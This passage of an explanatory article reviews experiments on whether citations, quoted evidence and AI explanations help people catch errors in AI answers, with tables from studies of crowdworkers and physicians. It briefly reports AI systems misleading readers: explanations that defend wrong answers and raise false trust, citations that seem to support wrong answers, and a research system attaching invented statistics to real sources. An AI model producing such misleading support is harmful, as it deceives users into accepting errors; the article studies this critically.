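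The researchers measured models' preference for links but didn't train a model on it. In otherwise identical pairs, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with a link 87% of the time, while six other preference models ranged from 27% to 85%. Human voters in the data did not share GPT-4's preference, so a developer who uses a model as the judge could train in a preference for links that users don't have. However, those votes came from general chat, where people may not want links, whereas Search Arena's users had chosen a search tool.

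The risk depends heavily on what the people giving feedback are asked to do. GopherCite's raters had to judge whether the quotation supported the answer, so an irrelevant one could lower the rating. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format biases in a dataset whose labels came from separate scores for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. A developer could also give credit only for links that have been checked and found to support the claim. Ordinary users can't indicate with a single vote whether a link does so, particularly if they haven't opened the page.

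### When higher trust does no harm

The two experiments kept the text the same and changed only the links, so any extra trust was bound to look undeserved. If answers with citations are more accurate, though, people should trust them more. Outside the laboratory, a link may be a sign that the system searched the web before answering, which often helps. Miroyan and colleagues report that search significantly improved Gemini models' accuracy on SimpleQA, to around 90%. In a separate test with the citations hidden, voters still preferred Gemini with search for factual questions, though not overall.

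Testing the reply requires a measure that includes accuracy. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of wrong answers among those people judge correct. Participants had a stake in judging correctly. AI explanations led them to accept more answers, and one kind of explanation produced much more false trust than the others. The study tested explanations, not citations, but the measure would work for both.

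Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a randomized experiment found that readers accept 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones when the answers have no links. With links, they accept 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones.

| Situation, per 100 answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links, 80 answers right | 56 | 10 | 15% |
| Links added to the same answers | 64 | 12 | 16% |
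| Links, and searching makes 90 answers right | 72 | 6 | 8% |

In the third row, readers become more trusting and still end up with fewer false beliefs, but the improvement comes from the search. A company that adds links without improving its answers gets the result in the second row. Once every answer must have links, their presence no longer helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

An experiment could separate these cases by using answers already known to be right or wrong, in the proportions that real systems produce, and showing the links to a random half of the readers. It would give readers a reason to judge the answers carefully and record which ones they accept. Running it with both a system that searches and one that doesn't would show how much of any benefit comes from better answers.

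The result should include the counts as well as the percentage. Between the first two rows, false trust hardly changes, but readers accept eight more right answers and two more wrong ones. That is better overall for film times, but worse for drug doses if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good.

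## Whether readers who look at sources catch errors

The earlier table of errors caught by checking is based on an invented figure of 70% for how often readers notice the problem when they compare an unsupported claim with its source. Several experiments have measured something similar by giving people evidence along with answers that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. The results range from about 80% to well under half.

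### The same articles shown in three ways

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the American public to judge 15 answers each. The answers gave details from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had a model write these wrong answers to be plausible, so one might say that a study done in Scotland took place in Alberta, Canada.

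Each group of 54 people saw one kind of evidence: the full article, the three paragraphs closest in wording to the answer, or a model's explanation. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it was or wasn't correct. They had actually told the model to justify the answer, though it sometimes argued against a wrong one anyway. They excluded articles for which a person had opened little or none of the evidence, so the results cover only readers who looked at the evidence.

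Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Irons and colleagues show accuracy on wrong answers only in a chart, but their other figures imply roughly these results per 100 answers, if exactly 30 were wrong:

| Evidence shown | Seconds per answer | Right answers accepted, of 70 | Wrong answers caught, of 30 | Correct judgements, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 64 | 22 | 86 |
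| Three paragraphs | 33 | 59 | 24 | 83 |
| Model's explanation | 25 | 69 | 12 | 81 |

People who read the explanation caught about 41% of the wrong answers, compared with 74% for those who read the full article and 81% for those who read the paragraphs. The explanation group's overall score still looks respectable because they accepted nearly every right answer, and most answers were right.

The overall score becomes even more misleading when errors are rarer. Suppose that each group kept accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates, but the share of wrong answers changed:

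| Evidence shown | Overall accuracy with 10% wrong | With 30% wrong | With 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 89% | 86% | 82% |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 83% | 82% |
| Model's explanation | 92% | 81% | 69% |

If 10% of answers were wrong, close to the 9% that Oumi found in AI Overviews, readers given the explanation would have the highest overall accuracy, even though they would miss six of every ten errors. A company that tested only overall accuracy would choose the explanation.

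People who saw the paragraphs also rejected more of the right answers, about 11 of the 70, compared with 6 among people who saw the full article. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected answers they couldn't fully confirm from the paragraphs. This would fit their finding that the groups were about equally accurate on simple answers, such as a location, and differed mainly on lists and summaries, which draw on more of the article.

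### Explanations that help people check

An older argument implies that a model's defence of its own answer would be a poor aid. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the AI's recommendation. Suppose an AI says there is a way through a maze. A line drawn from the entrance to the exit helps people check this, because following a line takes much less work than solving the maze, but a list of the features that influenced the AI's answer doesn't.

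Checking a source is better for confirming a claim than for refuting it. If the cited source doesn't support the claim, the claim is unproven but may still be true.

Fok and Weld listed 29 earlier comparisons. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed checking, people working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone. In the other 24, there was either no such gain or the same gain with only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. This neat split is suspect because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published. They say a short extract from a trusted source is one of the rare kinds of explanation that allow checking, at least for simple factual questions.

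Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared such extracts with explanations written by ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5. They split 80 crowdworkers into groups of 16 and gave each person 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia and meant them to be hard to judge. ChatGPT gave the wrong verdict on 22% of the claims.

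| What people saw | Minutes per claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right (%) | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | – | 61 | 49 |
| Ten Wikipedia paragraphs | 2.5 | 79 | 54 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 1.0 | 87 | 35 |
| The paragraphs and an explanation citing them | 2.7 | 87 | 43 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | – | 73 | 56 |

People were again about equally accurate overall with the paragraphs (73%) and with the explanation (74%). But when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse with its explanation than with no help.

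The fourth row most resembles a cited AI answer. People in that group took as long as those who had only the paragraphs, so they probably read them, but they still misjudged most of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. The groups are too small to tell whether 43% is really better than 35% or worse than 54%.

Even 54% is little better than chance, and far below the 81% of wrong answers that people caught with three paragraphs in the study by Irons and colleagues. The material behind the 54% figure was harder, though. People had about 1,900 words to read per claim, and every claim required at least two sentences of evidence. For nearly a fifth of the claims, the paragraphs didn't contain all the evidence needed.

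How the errors arose probably matters too. Irons and colleagues planted theirs, so an error was as likely to concern an easy detail as a hard one. ChatGPT made its own errors, presumably on claims where the evidence was confusing, and that evidence may have confused readers too. Errors in real AI answers are more like ChatGPT's, so 81% looks optimistic.

Some people also accepted a claim after failing to find evidence for it. One participant judged it true that the Bee Gees went on tour 11 times, which is false, despite reporting "just a couple of them" in the paragraphs. ChatGPT's explanation was correct that the evidence didn't support the claim. Readers who do this will miss claims that appear on none of the cited pages, the most common fault in Xu and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews.

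### Short quotations without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's output help raters. Crowdworkers who weren't selected for fact-checking skill judged sentences from Gemini's answers and could search the web. Some also saw output from the fact-checker, which had looked for evidence about each sentence, picked out short verbatim quotations, reasoned about them and given a verdict.

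The main results cover 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's verdicts were low-confidence, and about 40% of those verdicts were wrong. Nine groups each got a different kind of help and a tenth got none, with about 72 people in each group. People took about four minutes on average to judge a sentence.

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The people who received them never saw the fact-checker's verdict. Where that verdict was right, their accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for people without help. Where it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

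Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but people shown a wrong verdict did significantly worse than those with no help. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was no better than without help.

The overall benefit of quotations is uncertain. Its p-value was 0.023, but with nine kinds of help, there would be nearly a 20% chance of at least one result that good even if none of them worked (treating the comparisons as independent). In a later round, the workers had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and showing everything, including the fact-checker's confidence, made people less accurate than showing nothing.

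Practice may therefore improve paid raters' accuracy more than a better display would. Developers can also combine several raters' judgements. In a follow-up with quotations, individual workers were right about 75% of the time on the 280 sentences, compared with 84.5% for majority votes. An ordinary user usually reads alone and gets little practice or feedback in checking.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) concludes that raters should see a model's evidence but not its verdict. It also cites research in which seeing a model's answers led people to over-rely on them on items where the model had low confidence and human judgement was most needed.

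Citations can follow this advice by showing a claim next to a few sentences from the source, without a paragraph arguing that they match. But the quotations in this experiment came from a search for evidence for or against the sentence, not just evidence for it.

### Evidence one click away

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put the sources on the page itself instead of linking to them. They gave 208 non-experts eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two short documents that opened with a click. Participants could use the verdict or ask for more research. They had up to five minutes per claim and took about 30 minutes on average to complete the study.

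The researchers chose the claims so that half of the verdicts were wrong. People used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. They asked for more research on the rest, which included nearly two thirds of the wrong verdicts and 27% of the right ones. Asking for more research doesn't necessarily mean they recognized an error. The study had only four wrong verdicts, so the result may depend heavily on which four they were.

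Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. They were in a paid study that asked them to assess an AI, so the rate is weak evidence of how often Google users would open such documents. It does show that many non-experts will read evidence when their task is to check and the evidence is in front of them.

In Warren and colleagues' experiment, unlike in the earlier studies, explanations didn't significantly increase people's use of wrong verdicts. One reason may be that the explanation came with the documents, whereas in the study by Irons and colleagues it replaced the article. That can't be the whole reason, because Jain and colleagues found that reasoning and verdicts did harm even when quotations accompanied them. Everyone in Warren and colleagues' experiment saw a verdict, with or without an explanation, so the experiment couldn't measure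 the effect of the verdict. Explanations did seem to replace some reading. Just over half of the people who got an explanation opened every document, compared with 83% of those without one.

Warren and colleagues withheld the names of the sources, and participants said this made the evidence hard to trust. Some looked for other signs of reliability and gave more weight to documents with statistics. This is risky because the research system TrajectoryKit often attached invented statistics to real sources.

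Every group in that experiment had evidence, so it can't show how much the documents helped. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding sources to answers reduced people's reliance on wrong answers and increased their reliance on right ones. According to Warren and colleagues, participants in that study clicked on sources only 22% to 28% of the time.

This is the best evidence that citations can help ordinary readers catch errors, but it comes from favourable conditions. The researchers had checked that the sources contained correct information, so a reader who opened one had a good chance of finding the right answer. When a real system gets something wrong, the cited page may contain the same mistake.

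### Physicians and supportive-looking citations

In August 2026, Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested whether people who know the subject resist a misleading source, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. The participants were 46 physicians working in dermatology, most of them with at least four years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions before and after help from CORA, a system that cites medical guidelines and a textbook, which gave 736 pairs of answers.

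The physicians first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer and up to five cited passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and marked whether each passage supported the answer. Finally, they could change their own answer. Nobody told them that some of CORA's answers and citations were wrong. The designers expected the session to take 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes per question.

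The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In six of those 23 cases, CORA had agreed with the physician's first answer, so the change may have been a slip. The table shows what the physicians did when CORA could have changed the outcome for better or worse.

| Situation | Physician saw at least one supporting citation | Physician saw none |
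|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who saw no support for CORA's wrong answer almost always kept their own correct answer. When a citation seemed to support the wrong answer, they abandoned their correct one in 15 of 23 cases.

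They had some reason to be guided by support. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. CORA was right on 143 of the 154 questions where most of the physicians saw at least one supporting citation, but on only 25 of the other 38. A reader who rejected every answer without apparent support would have caught 13 of CORA's 24 wrong answers and missed 11, but would also have rejected 25 right ones. Just over half of the wrong answers in this sample therefore lacked apparent support, close to the invented 50% used earlier.

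By Rashkin and colleagues' definition, a source can support a wrong answer, although Chanda and colleagues say that no source could truly have done so. A textbook can be out of date and still say exactly what the answer says. The answer key to an exam question can also be wrong. Some of the physicians who changed their minds may therefore have read the source correctly. Others probably mistook a passage on the right disease for evidence of the particular answer, which is the explanation Chanda and colleagues favour.

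### What the physicians' results imply for laypeople

Unlike a typical layperson, the physicians knew the subject, had already reached the right answer in the cases that matter here, and had to assess each passage before deciding. If passages that seem to support a wrong answer can still lead physicians to abandon a right one, patients reading the same passages are unlikely to do better.

But the study doesn't show how much worse a patient would do, or even that the citations caused the physicians' mistakes. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, and the wrong answers with apparent support may have been more plausible to begin with. The physicians also judged support themselves after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have been more willing to call a passage supportive. The key figure is based on 23 decisions, and its margin of error runs from 17% to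 53%.

Laypeople would also make a different kind of mistake. Most don't already know the right answer about a rare skin disease, so they would usually accept a wrong answer from the start rather than abandon a right one. They lack the knowledge to notice when a passage is about the wrong stage of a disease. But a layperson who reads literally might notice that a passage never states what the answer claims, whereas a physician may unconsciously fill in the gap.

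Few studies seem to have directly tested whether laypeople can judge if a technical source supports a claim. The lay participants in the experiments above read popular science articles, Wikipedia and other web pages, so the results may not carry over to technical sources such as the abstract of a drug trial.

Some indirect evidence suggests that technical sources would be harder to check. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), laypeople rated scientific conclusions as more credible and more widely applicable than experts did, even though most of the laypeople had university degrees, often in scientific fields. A reader who does the same might accept a study of 40 patients as support for a claim about everyone with the disease.

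A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could pair medical abstracts with either an accurate claim or a slightly overstated one, such as "the drug does not work" for a trial that only failed to detect an effect. They could ask laypeople and specialists whether each abstract supports its claim, showing half of each group the full abstract and the other half only the relevant sentence. Comparing the halves would show how much of the difficulty comes from finding the evidence and how much from understanding it.

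### Help with deciding what to check

Readers of a long answer can't check every claim, so some tools suggest where to start. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested one such tool with 18 regular users of language models, aged 18 to 26. Each participant prepared two long AI answers for a teammate and could make five checks in each, for example by opening a Wikipedia page. In one answer, every sentence had a label showing low, medium or high estimated support. For the other, U-Lens listed specific doubtful details in order of priority and described what might be wrong.

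With U-Lens, people used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on statements without an error, compared with 1.75 with the simple labels. They also finished in about 22 minutes rather than 29. Their judgements after checking were correct 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but that difference could be due to chance in a study of this size. Both versions gave access to the same sources, so the experiment tests the effect of guidance, not the effect of having sources.

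After finding an error, people still had to judge the statement. Nearly all of the statements they checked with U-Lens contained an error, yet more than a quarter of their judgements weren't correct, though some of these may have been cases where they put off deciding. Six participants also worried that jumping between marked details broke up their reading. One said they read the unmarked text less carefully, which would make errors that the tool misses harder to catch.

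Tools that pick out evidence also make mistakes. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes one that extracts passages from cited papers and labels how they relate to a claim. The tool labelled as supporting 73.5% of the passages that a human judge considered supporting, so a reader who relied on its labels would sometimes miss supporting evidence.

These experiments also don't show how much extra time would help, because none of them gave some people longer than others for the same task. Si and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between the time people spent on a claim and their accuracy. But people probably spend longer on harder claims, which could hide a benefit of reading slowly. An experiment could measure the effect of time by randomly giving people one, three or ten minutes with the same source.
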